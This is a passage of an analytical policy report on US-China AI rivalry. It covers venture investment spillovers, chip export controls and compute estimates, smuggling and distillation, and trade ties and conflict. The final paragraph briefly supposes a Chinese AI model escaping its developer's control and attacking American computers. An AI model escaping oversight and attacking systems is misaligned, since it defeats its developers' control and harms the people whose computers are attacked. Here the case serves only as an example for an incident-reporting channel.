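This evidence is the hardest to reconcile with the assumption that venture capital is easy to replace. In the earlier calculation, it would put *r* below zero. If Americans put $20 billion into Chinese AI before 2022 and the same ratio applied, their absence would have cost Chinese companies about $50 billion, or 46 percent of everything they raised. That estimate is surely too high, because the ratio is based on the number of start-ups, not dollars, and China had state funds that kept investing when private ones stopped. But the evidence still casts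 doubt on a confident guess that 90 percent of American funding for young companies would be replaced.

Paine's study also suggests that the law achieved some of its purpose. Before the law, American and Chinese biotech start-ups that worked on similar treatments and shared a Chinese investor tended to advance together. Afterward this link weakened, and the Chinese companies fell further behind. The American companies suffered too. Those with Chinese investors had been 22 percent more likely to register drug trials in China, and after the law they more often suspended projects or licensed them to others.

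Chinese investment in the United States has continued to shrink, from $26.1 billion in 2021 to under $6 billion in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

Blocking takeovers seems to do similar harm. *Shielding or Stifling* (2025) examined acquisitions that the US government stopped between 2008 and 2017. After news of the first blocked deal in a sector, entrepreneurial firms in that sector produced 18 percent fewer patented innovations, and the effect lasted about three years. If China's start-ups respond as American ones did, the Manus order will lead to fewer inventions in China too.

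### What comes back to America

Qiu's *Venture Capital Networks and Cross-Border Startup Knowledge Spillovers* is the research closest to an American fund's position in China. Qiu studied foreign companies that got their first American venture investment between 2000 and 2017, excluding investments by corporations. Qiu matched each patent the companies had before the deal with a similar patent whose owner had no American investor. Qiu used these earlier patents because the American investor could not have influenced them.

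In an average year before the deal, Americans cited 18.9 percent of these patents. After the deal, the chance of a citation rose by 3.51 percentage points, a relative increase of 18.6 percent. Inventors in third countries did not cite the patents more often, as they should have if American investors had simply picked the best companies.

The increase was largest among American companies whose investors had previously worked with the fund that made the foreign deal. Companies in the fund's own city showed no such effect. In 2005, for example, the American firm Alta Partners invested in Biovitrum, a Swedish drug company with a patented way of joining two parts of a molecule. Array BioPharma, an American company backed by some of Alta's earlier partners, used the method in 2008. The next American citation of the patent came in 2014.

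Closely connected American companies also produced about 10 percent more patents after the foreign deal than more distant ones, and 22 percent more in the foreign company's fields. They were slightly more likely to be sold or go public within five years. Qiu's estimates are more persuasive than a plain before-and-after comparison because the third countries provide a check, but they cover start-ups from many countries and provide little evidence about China in particular.

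The patents were public all along, so the investor did not have to reveal any secrets. It was enough that somebody at a fund knew the Swedish company's work and mentioned it to the right people.

### Two flows through the same investor

Akcigit and colleagues, and Qiu, both find that knowledge moves towards the investor's country. This supports the case for American investment in China, since Americans would learn from it, and gives Chinese officials good reason to be wary. But neither measured how much a start-up learns from its investor. Paine's results on drug trials suggest that start-ups gain too, because Chinese investors helped American companies enter a market they would otherwise have found difficult. An American investor can do the same for a Chinese company that wants customers in California.

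So the deal adds to both *a* and *b*, but nobody has measured the two on a common scale, and an 18.6 percent rise in citations can't be compared with the value of good advice on hiring. They are also hard to separate, because the partner who sits on the board both gives the advice and hears about the product. A passive stake avoids most of the help to China but gives up most of the learning. That trade-off is reasonable if the start-up has more to learn than the investor, and poor if it has less.

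Which side has more to learn probably varies by field. Akcigit and colleagues found that countries tend to invest in fields where they are behind. In their model, the benefit of such investment shrinks as the gap closes. By that reasoning, an American investor would learn more from a Chinese humanoid-robot maker than from a Chinese language-model developer.

### From patents and drugs to AI

Patents are a poor measure of what AI developers know. The most valuable knowledge in a company like Moonshot is how to prepare data, which experiments failed and how to keep a training run stable on thousands of chips. Companies mostly keep this secret or publish it in papers, so little of it shows up in patent citations. The studies could therefore have missed the learning that matters most. But an investor who sits on a board will rarely hear enough about a training method to reproduce it.

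Much of the rest is already freely available in open-weight models and technical reports. In Akcigit and colleagues' model, investors gain less where knowledge spreads easily without them. Qiu's effect also depended on Americans overlooking a foreign company's work. That was easy with a Swedish chemistry patent in 2005 but is much less likely with a famous Chinese AI model. The Hangzhou customer-service company is more like Qiu's cases because few Americans have heard of it.

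The timescales also differ, since the patent studies follow countries for five years after a deal, while DeepSeek matched the general approach of OpenAI's first reasoning model in four months. If rivals can copy a method that quickly, an investor who learns of it early gains only a short head start.

Biotechnology, like AI, needs a lot of money before there is much to sell. But drug companies depend on patents and on regulators in each country, so a foreign investor who knows the local rules is hard to replace. AI developers can sell access to their models over the internet, and investors have recently offered the leading Chinese developers more money than they asked for. Paine's 10 percent loss is therefore probably a bad forecast for Moonshot and a better one for small companies that make AI chips or medical software, where development is slow and few investors understand the product.

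Both *a* and *b* therefore look small for Moonshot. The Hangzhou company could gain more if an experienced American firm held a tenth of its shares, and that firm could also learn more.

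## Whether chip controls slow Chinese AI

A Chinese developer that loses an American investor can usually find a Chinese one, but it will struggle to replace Nvidia's chips. Money is less useful to a developer that has trouble buying chips, so how much an American investment would help Moonshot depends partly on how well the chip controls work.

### How the controls should work

Training a model takes thousands of chips doing multiplications at the same time. An H100, Nvidia's best chip of 2022, might sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which China's draft export catalogue would start to restrict a model, would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Running the finished model also takes chips, and because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token it writes, memory speed can matter more than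 arithmetic speed.

American export rules classify chips mainly by how fast they do arithmetic. The rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since 2023, data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower ones, have needed a licence for export to China.

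| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3.4 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8.0 | Presumption of denial |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 | None (Chinese-made) |

The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. This makes it poor for training models but good for serving them. A limit on arithmetic speed doesn't account for that difference.

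Controls on chip-making tools work more slowly than controls on chips. A chip sold today will be out of date in a few years, while a good factory keeps producing chips. Epoch AI expects the limits on lithography machines, which print the circuits, to hold back SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

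A ban on chips sends Nvidia's would-be customers to Huawei, but a ban on chipmaking tools limits how many of them Huawei can supply.

### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls.

- October 2022: BIS restricted advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia then designed versions for China with slower links between chips.
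- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits and caught those versions too. Nvidia designed the H20.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security added more tools and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor.
- April 2025: The US government required a licence for the H20. It reversed course in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.
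- January 2026: BIS began to consider licences for the H200 case by case.
- May 2026: In guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that the licence rule also covers the foreign units of companies with headquarters in China.
- November 2026: BIS restricted overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China.

Under the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, and the seller may ship China no more than half as many chips as it ships to American customers. The sale must not delay any American order, the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export. Routing the chips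 through the United States let the government collect a 25 percent tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

### Approved chips and shipped chips

Companies asked to send China 3.4 million AI chips, according to licence records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)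 notes that the Pentagon added some recipients only after BIS had approved their licences.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so Nvidia's accounts are better evidence of deliveries. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced a halt to these shipments on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent.

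Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* puts the price of AI chips in the tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, or 9 percent of the approved number. More may have been delivered in other quarters, but counting approvals as deliveries could overstate China's new supply several times.

### What each side predicts

If the controls work, Chinese developers should be short of compute and their best models should trail the American ones. Those who favour selling to China expect the controls to backfire, with Chinese chips improving faster than they would if Nvidia were in the market. Both could happen, so Chinese models could lag now and China could still be a stronger rival in the 2030s.

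A shortage of compute should produce a lag of a certain length. Let *k* be how many times more compute the leader has than the follower. Let *g* be the factor by which the compute behind the best models grows each year, counting better methods as extra compute. If the two are equally skilled, the follower trails by

log *k* / log *g*

years. Epoch AI's estimate that 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China makes *k* about 7. If *g* is 10, the lag comes to about ten months. So in a field growing this quickly even a seven-fold shortage costs less than a year, and a lag of a few months is not proof that the controls have failed.

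The same formula gives a rough idea of what particular chips are worth. According to Epoch AI, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Change in China's compute | Change in the lag |
|---|---|
| Lose the smuggled third | 2.1 months longer |
| Gain 80,000 H200s (roughly one quarter's sales) | 0.2 months shorter |
| Gain 880,000 H200s (if every approved chip were an H200 and arrived) | 1.9 months shorter |
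| Gain 3 million H200s | 4.8 months shorter |

If *g* were 4 instead of 10, every figure would be two-thirds larger. The figure of 3 million H200s is an example from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which warns that that many in 2026 would exceed what China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

The formula leaves out what a follower learns from the leader's public results, which shortens the lag. It also treats *k* as fixed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* places self-improving AI systems at the center of the debate over controls. If such systems did most of the research, a country with more chips would in effect have more researchers, and its lead could become self-reinforcing.

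### Compute and chip output

Most of the estimates are in H100-equivalents. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip's value in this unit is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. The measure ignores memory and software, so it overrates chips that are hard to program.

The 10 percent estimate of China's share comes from customs records and estimates of domestic production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* sorts chips by buyer instead and finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that this share had been falling. Smuggled chips may explain much of the difference. By either estimate, China has far less compute than the United States.

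Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output from the number of chips that each of the company's memory sources could support. The estimate is 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Because each chip is weaker than an Nvidia H100, the 2026 total equals only 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of about 23 million. Even at the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty range, Huawei reaches 6 percent of Nvidia's compute.

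About 510,000 of those 1.5 million chips depend on memory from old foreign stockpiles or smugglers. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia by then to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, an advantage of about 100 to 1. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The memory controls may therefore limit Chinese output more than the better-known ban on finished chips does.

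Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a useful check on these totals. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures. Epoch AI puts this at 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It is also about as much capacity as Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales would have delivered in a single quarter.

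### How far the models trail

A popular measure comes from Arena, the site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points and ByteDance's best model had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). That is the 2.7 percent gap in the Stanford survey, but the percentage means little, since the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. A gap of 39 points is easier to understand as votes. On a scale of this kind the stronger model should win a share of

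1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

of the comparisons. Users who preferred the Chinese model 44 percent of the time were hardly noticing a difference, though few of them were asking it to do a week of programming.

The lag between American and Chinese AI is the time between the dates on which a model from each country first reached the same level. This measure depends on the tests chosen and leaves out unreleased models. DeepSeek took four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months.

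Those lags are a little shorter than the ten months from the formula. The difference is too small to be strong evidence, but a shorter lag is what we would expect if Chinese developers had more compute than the estimates include, used it better, or learned from American models.

### Signs of a backfire

Huawei's output of AI chips nearly doubled in 2026. The controls may have contributed little to that growth, because Beijing was already funding a domestic chip industry before they began, and nobody can know how much Huawei would have produced if China had kept buying freely from Nvidia.

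Epoch AI's chip comparison gives little support to the idea that chip controls backfire. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei does plan to stack layers of circuits, which looks like an invention that a shortage might prompt. But its first stacked Ascend chip is expected in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to ship stacked chips.

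Huawei is closer to Nvidia in serving models than in training them. Epoch AI assumes that a Huawei 950DT costs $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, but Nvidia's offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Huawei also connects 384 chips into one fast system, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72.

Chinese programmers are getting used to domestic hardware as well. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a report by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Keeping so many chips working together is harder than getting enough computing power from them. If each chip sustained 10^14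 operations a second, in about eight days the cluster could perform as many operations as DeepSeek V3's entire training required.

The controls have therefore probably sped up the adoption of Chinese chips, and more users should lead to better software. There is much less evidence that the controls have sped up the development of the chips themselves.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers also get smuggled compute, which doesn't appear in licence records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. It collected court cases and press investigations alleging the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted the doubtful ones, and scaled up the rest to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000.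 Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by what each one probably sells, which gave about 700,000.

The two estimates agree fairly well, but both rest on guesses about hidden activity, and the detection rate could be anything from 10 to 80 percent. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, though customs errors can also produce such gaps. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government and corporate records as well as trade data to trace restricted chips to Chinese universities and through Southeast Asia.

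Tighter rules make smuggling more profitable. During the H20 ban, between April and July 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI. Many of these chips were newer and much faster than the H20, so the ban may have pushed some buyers towards better chips.

Rented compute is even harder to measure. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent restricted chips abroad without breaking US law. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* suggests that cloud providers do not tell the public or the US government how much they rent out. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) thinks that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. If that is right, and smuggled chips were about a third of China's stock, as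 Epoch AI estimates, then rented compute is at most about as large as smuggled compute.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how the two channels can overlap. It bought at least 136,000 Nvidia processors and rented chips to Alibaba and others. Nvidia's inspectors found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Some of the remaining 50,000 may have gone to China, but investigators have not established that.

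The November rule is meant to close the rental channel. Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, less than a hundredth the size of Horinger. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

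### Better methods

Developers who are short of chips have good reason to use them efficiently, and Chinese companies have become skilled at it. If they got twice as much out of each chip as American companies do, the effective *k* would halve and the lag would shrink from ten months to less than seven.

But a method that spreads to everyone doesn't change *k*. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish much of what they find, and American developers can apply it to seven times as much compute. Efficiency therefore shortens China's lag only to the extent that Chinese developers stay more efficient than American ones. It also makes the controls harder to judge. They may have backfired by pushing Chinese developers to invent these methods, but those developers would have needed the methods less if the controls hadn't made compute scarce.

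### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

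*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in July talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese AI development called it one factor among several.

Distillation can replace compute because a developer that copies good answers from a stronger model avoids much of the trial and error that produced them. If the US official is right, the controls may be keeping China short of chips as intended while American companies' products make up for the shortage. The remedy would then be to police customer accounts, and stricter chip limits would achieve less.

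DeepSeek's first reasoning model is some evidence against the strong version of that view. OpenAI hid its own model's reasoning steps, so DeepSeek could not train on them, yet it caught up in four months. How much distillation contributed to newer Chinese models is unknown. A cleaner test would use a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public. Few outsiders could collect its outputs, so if Chinese developers took much longer to match it than they take to match public models, distillation would explain a good part of their usual speed.

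### The 2026 licences as an experiment

The licences seem to offer a chance to test whether the controls slow Chinese AI. Some Chinese companies got permission to buy H200s, so a researcher could compare their later models with those of companies that didn't. The best comparison would be with companies whose suppliers applied for licences unsuccessfully, because those companies also wanted the chips.

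The comparison would still be poor. BIS did not choose the buyers at random, and the approved ones include some of China's richest companies, which could have bought or rented other chips anyway. The records don't show how many chips each company received. A chip that arrived in September may not affect a finished model until well into 2027, and by then the same companies will have come under the new limits on rented compute. If 80,000 chips shorten the national lag by about six days, the effect will also be too small to detect in test scores, so failing to find it would not show that the chips made no difference.

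The licence figures are more useful as evidence of demand. Suppliers asked to ship almost four times as many chips as BIS approved. Some probably asked for more than they needed because they expected cuts, but requests on this scale are hard to reconcile with the claim that China already has plenty of compute. They are more consistent with a shortage that Beijing is willing to accept to support its own industry.

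They might also help settle whether an Nvidia sale replaces a Huawei sale. If so, Huawei's orders or prices should have dipped while the H200s were arriving and should recover after the halt. If memory limits Huawei's output, as Epoch AI believes, Huawei will have sold every chip it could make in both periods.

### Data that would decide the matter

Nvidia and AMD know how many chips of each type they deliver to each buyer every month. BIS could require them to report these figures, which would replace the guesses about licensed sales. Cloud companies could report how much compute their Chinese customers use. ChinaTalk thinks the US government needs this information to enforce its existing rules at all. Chinese developers could disclose how much computation they used for each model, as DeepSeek did for V3, which would help researchers distinguish the effects of better methods from those of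 hidden chips. Researchers would also need Huawei's yearly output and prices from before 2022, split by the origin of the memory and the processor, to test whether the controls have backfired.

Prices in China's grey market may be the most practical measure of the controls' effect, because journalists can collect them without permission. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. That premium would disappear if Chinese developers had all the compute they wanted. It also reduces how many chips investors' money can buy. The $500 million on offer to Moonshot would buy almost 17,000 H200s at $30,000 each, but only 8,000 to 11,000 at smugglers' prices.

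## Whether economic ties restrain conflict

Chip controls might set China back several months and still be a bad policy if breaking US–China economic ties made war more likely. People have long expected trade to prevent wars. *Economic Freedom and Peace* (Gartzke, 2005) quotes Immanuel Kant, who thought the spirit of commerce would sooner or later prevail in every country, and the English free-trade advocate Richard Cobden, who called commerce "the grand panacea".

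Liberal scholars now usually argue that countries that trade a lot have more to lose by fighting. Realists, who think governments care above all about security, answer that depending on a rival makes a country vulnerable, so its government may try to seize the markets and raw materials it can't count on getting through trade. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay in the journal International Security, finds considerable evidence for both views.

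### What each side would lose

In *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) doubt that the fear of losing trade prevents many disputes. In their example, countries A and B both want $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting costs A $20, so a war is worth $30 to A on average. Fighting costs B between $0 and $40, and only B knows the exact amount. A makes one offer to split the money, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

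In a hypothetical example, country A offers country B $30, which B accepts if fighting would cost it at least $20. If the two countries also have trade that earns each of them $10 and that a war would destroy, A knows that B has more to lose, so it offers only $20. B still fights in exactly the same cases.

The example is less convincing than it looks, because A would lose its $10 too and $30 is not A's best offer. If A instead chooses the offer with the highest average return, trade does reduce the risk of war:

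| Who would lose $10 of trade | A's best offer to B | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $40 | 25% |
| Only B | $35 | 12.5% |
| Only A | $45 | 12.5% |
| Both | $40 | 0% |

Trade reduces the risk of war most when both countries would lose from one. If only one country depends on the other, the independent country can use half of that dependence to get a better deal. Gartzke and colleagues state a general result for what they call symmetric bargains, so whether trade restrains conflict depends partly on how the two sides negotiate.

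They also explain how ties could prevent a war without deterring anyone. Governments often fight because neither can tell whether the other is bluffing. A government that damages a valuable economic tie shows that it is serious, and its rival can then make a better offer before fighting starts. In 1956 the United States, without having to send a fleet, sold British pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to the International Monetary Fund until Britain stopped its attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal.

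Gartzke and colleagues tested whether economic ties made pairs of neighbouring countries and major powers less likely to begin a dispute involving at least a threat of force in a given year between 1951 and 1985. Financial and monetary ties usually predicted fewer such disputes, while trade had little or no separate effect. But investors avoid countries they expect to fight each other, so the link may exist partly because peace attracts investment. The period also ends before the United States and China had large economic ties.

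### Expectations and chokepoints

The political scientist Dale Copeland tries to reconcile liberals and realists in *Economic Interdependence and War*. In a scholarly roundtable on the book, H-Diplo quotes its central idea, that what matters is "a state's expectations of the future trade and investment environment". Let *G* be what a country gains from a year of trade and *C* what a sudden cut-off would cost it after its industries have come to rely on imports. If *p* is the chance of a cut-off, trade is worth

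(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *C*.

If a country gains $10 billion when trade continues and loses $30 billion when it is cut off, trade has an expected value of $6 billion to a government that sees a 10 percent chance of a cut-off. At a 50 percent chance, the expected value is minus $10 billion. With a tenth as much trade, the government would have only a tenth as much reason to keep the peace in the first case or to be alarmed in the second. Japan got most of its oil from the United States in 1941. After the US government froze Japanese assets that summer and the oil stopped, Japan's leaders decided to attack while they still had oil reserves.

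Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, argue that a weaker country may prefer war, even while it is rising, if stronger countries can limit how it invests its resources. This argument applies to denial because chip controls are such a limit, although China's vast home market makes it much harder to constrain than Japan was in 1941.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) describes how governments exploit such dependence. Many networks route most payments, data or parts through a few hubs. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut a rival out (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for example, the payments network SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the European Union ordered it to. A country that is shut out will look for an alternative, as a chip buyer does when its supply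 is cut off, and other countries that see this happen may do the same.

### The lesson of 1914

The European powers went to war in 1914 even though Britain had been Germany's largest export market the year before and capital had moved between them more freely than it would for decades afterwards.

Financial ties had seemed to help keep the peace just before that. In 1911 France sent troops to the Moroccan capital, and Germany demanded compensation. Gartzke and colleagues recount that French and British funds left German banks, a financial crisis followed in September, and Germany conceded in November. They read the withdrawals as a costly signal of resolve. But frightened bankers may only have been protecting their money, in which case Germany would have learned little from the withdrawals about what the French and British governments would do.

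The German central bank then built up its gold reserves so that the country would be less exposed next time. Most investors noticed the danger only in the last week of July 1914, when Austria-Hungary was already declaring war on Serbia. The economic ties had not changed much in three years, but the dispute now involved alliances and, as several governments saw it, their survival as great powers. Many leaders also expected a short war, so they underestimated what they would lose.

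Copeland's account can explain part of this, because German leaders worried about being shut out of foreign markets and about Russia's growing strength. But a theory based on leaders' expectations is easy to fit to past events, since historians can usually find evidence that some minister was worried.

### Predictions for chips, minerals and shares

| | AI chips | Rare earths | Shares in Chinese AI developers |
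|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal view | Sales give China something to lose | Supplies give America something to lose | Investments give America a little to lose |
| Gartzke and colleagues | A costly halt to sales shows American resolve | A costly halt to supplies shows Chinese resolve | A sell-off shows resolve only if the holdings are large |
| Copeland | Sales reassure China only while it expects them to continue | Supplies reassure America only while it expects them to continue | Stakes reassure nobody who expects a ban |
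| Farrell and Newman | America can coerce China until China makes its own | China can coerce America until America refines its own | Small stakes control nothing that a rival needs |

The events of 2025 and 2026 can test some of these predictions, mainly those about coercion, but they are a poor test of whether economic ties prevent war because neither government came close to starting one.

### Rare earths and the truce

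Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets, which go into cars, missiles and hard drives. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. It began to control exports of some of them in April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs sharply, and widened the controls that October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April controls soon affected American manufacturers, and in May Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets.

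The US government relaxed some of its chip policy under this pressure. When it let Nvidia sell the H20 again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the decision was part of the negotiations over magnets. Farrell and Newman would expect this when each side controls a hub that the other needs. It is also evidence that chip controls can harm the United States in ways other than reducing Nvidia's revenue.

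Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025 and agreed to a one-year truce. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to effectively remove its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, and to stop retaliating against American chip companies. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the suspended controls also covered industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology.

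Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and set up a Board of Trade for non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). China also agreed to buy farm products and Boeing jets. At a September summit in Washington, the two leaders agreed to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods and extended the truce by two months, according to The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). But American officials complained that rare-earth deliveries were falling short. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) adds that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods.

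The technology disputes continued throughout. In October the US government told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and Treasury proposed its flat ban on investment in Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry protested the order to agencies and, in the same statement, asked the United States to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Rhodium Group was already calling the truce shaky, and China had proposed new limits on its own AI exports.

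China nevertheless extended its suspension of the rare-earth controls on 9 November, a day before the truce was due to expire. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* that both governments formalised the extension, which lasts until 10 January 2027.

A harder test came a week later, on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" (蔺, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The obvious countermeasure was to let another suspension, which covered a separate group of minerals, end as scheduled that month.

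Instead, China extended it on 24 November. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) gives two end dates, 27 January and the end of 2027. If the 27 January date is right, China has only postponed the decision, and its threat remains.

By early December the truce still held on paper despite the October and November measures. This counts against the simplest version of weaponised interdependence, in which each restriction provokes another. Chinese officials may have wanted to protect the tariff talks or save their strongest measure for a worse dispute. They can also delay export licences without announcing it, which would look much like the shortfall American officials described. They still have time to respond, because data centres above the new limit don't need a licence until February.

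The record fits Gartzke and colleagues' argument fairly well. They cite research finding that countries with close ties have more non-military conflicts but fewer military ones, and the two governments used tariffs, magnets and chips to show how far they would go. Copeland would probably look at how both have since tried to depend less on each other, with China building its own chips and the United States paying for its own mines and magnet factories. If they succeed, each will be less able to hurt the other and will have less to lose from a break.

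### Shenzhen and the talks on AI

Trump and Xi held their latest summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. The summit lasted an hour and was their third that year (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump told Xi that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The talks brought no tariff changes (China Briefing, *Shenzhen APEC 2026*, 2026). The two expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, less than four weeks before the truce runs out.

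Treasury Secretary Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI take major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the November 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would be hard to verify, because nobody can tell from a missile strike whether an officer thought about it or just approved what a machine recommended.

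At the September summit, the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel should help most with accidents. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and attacked American computers, both governments would want the Americans to know that Beijing had not ordered the attack. The channel would help less in a confrontation over territory, where each side has reason to exaggerate its own resolve and to doubt the other's.

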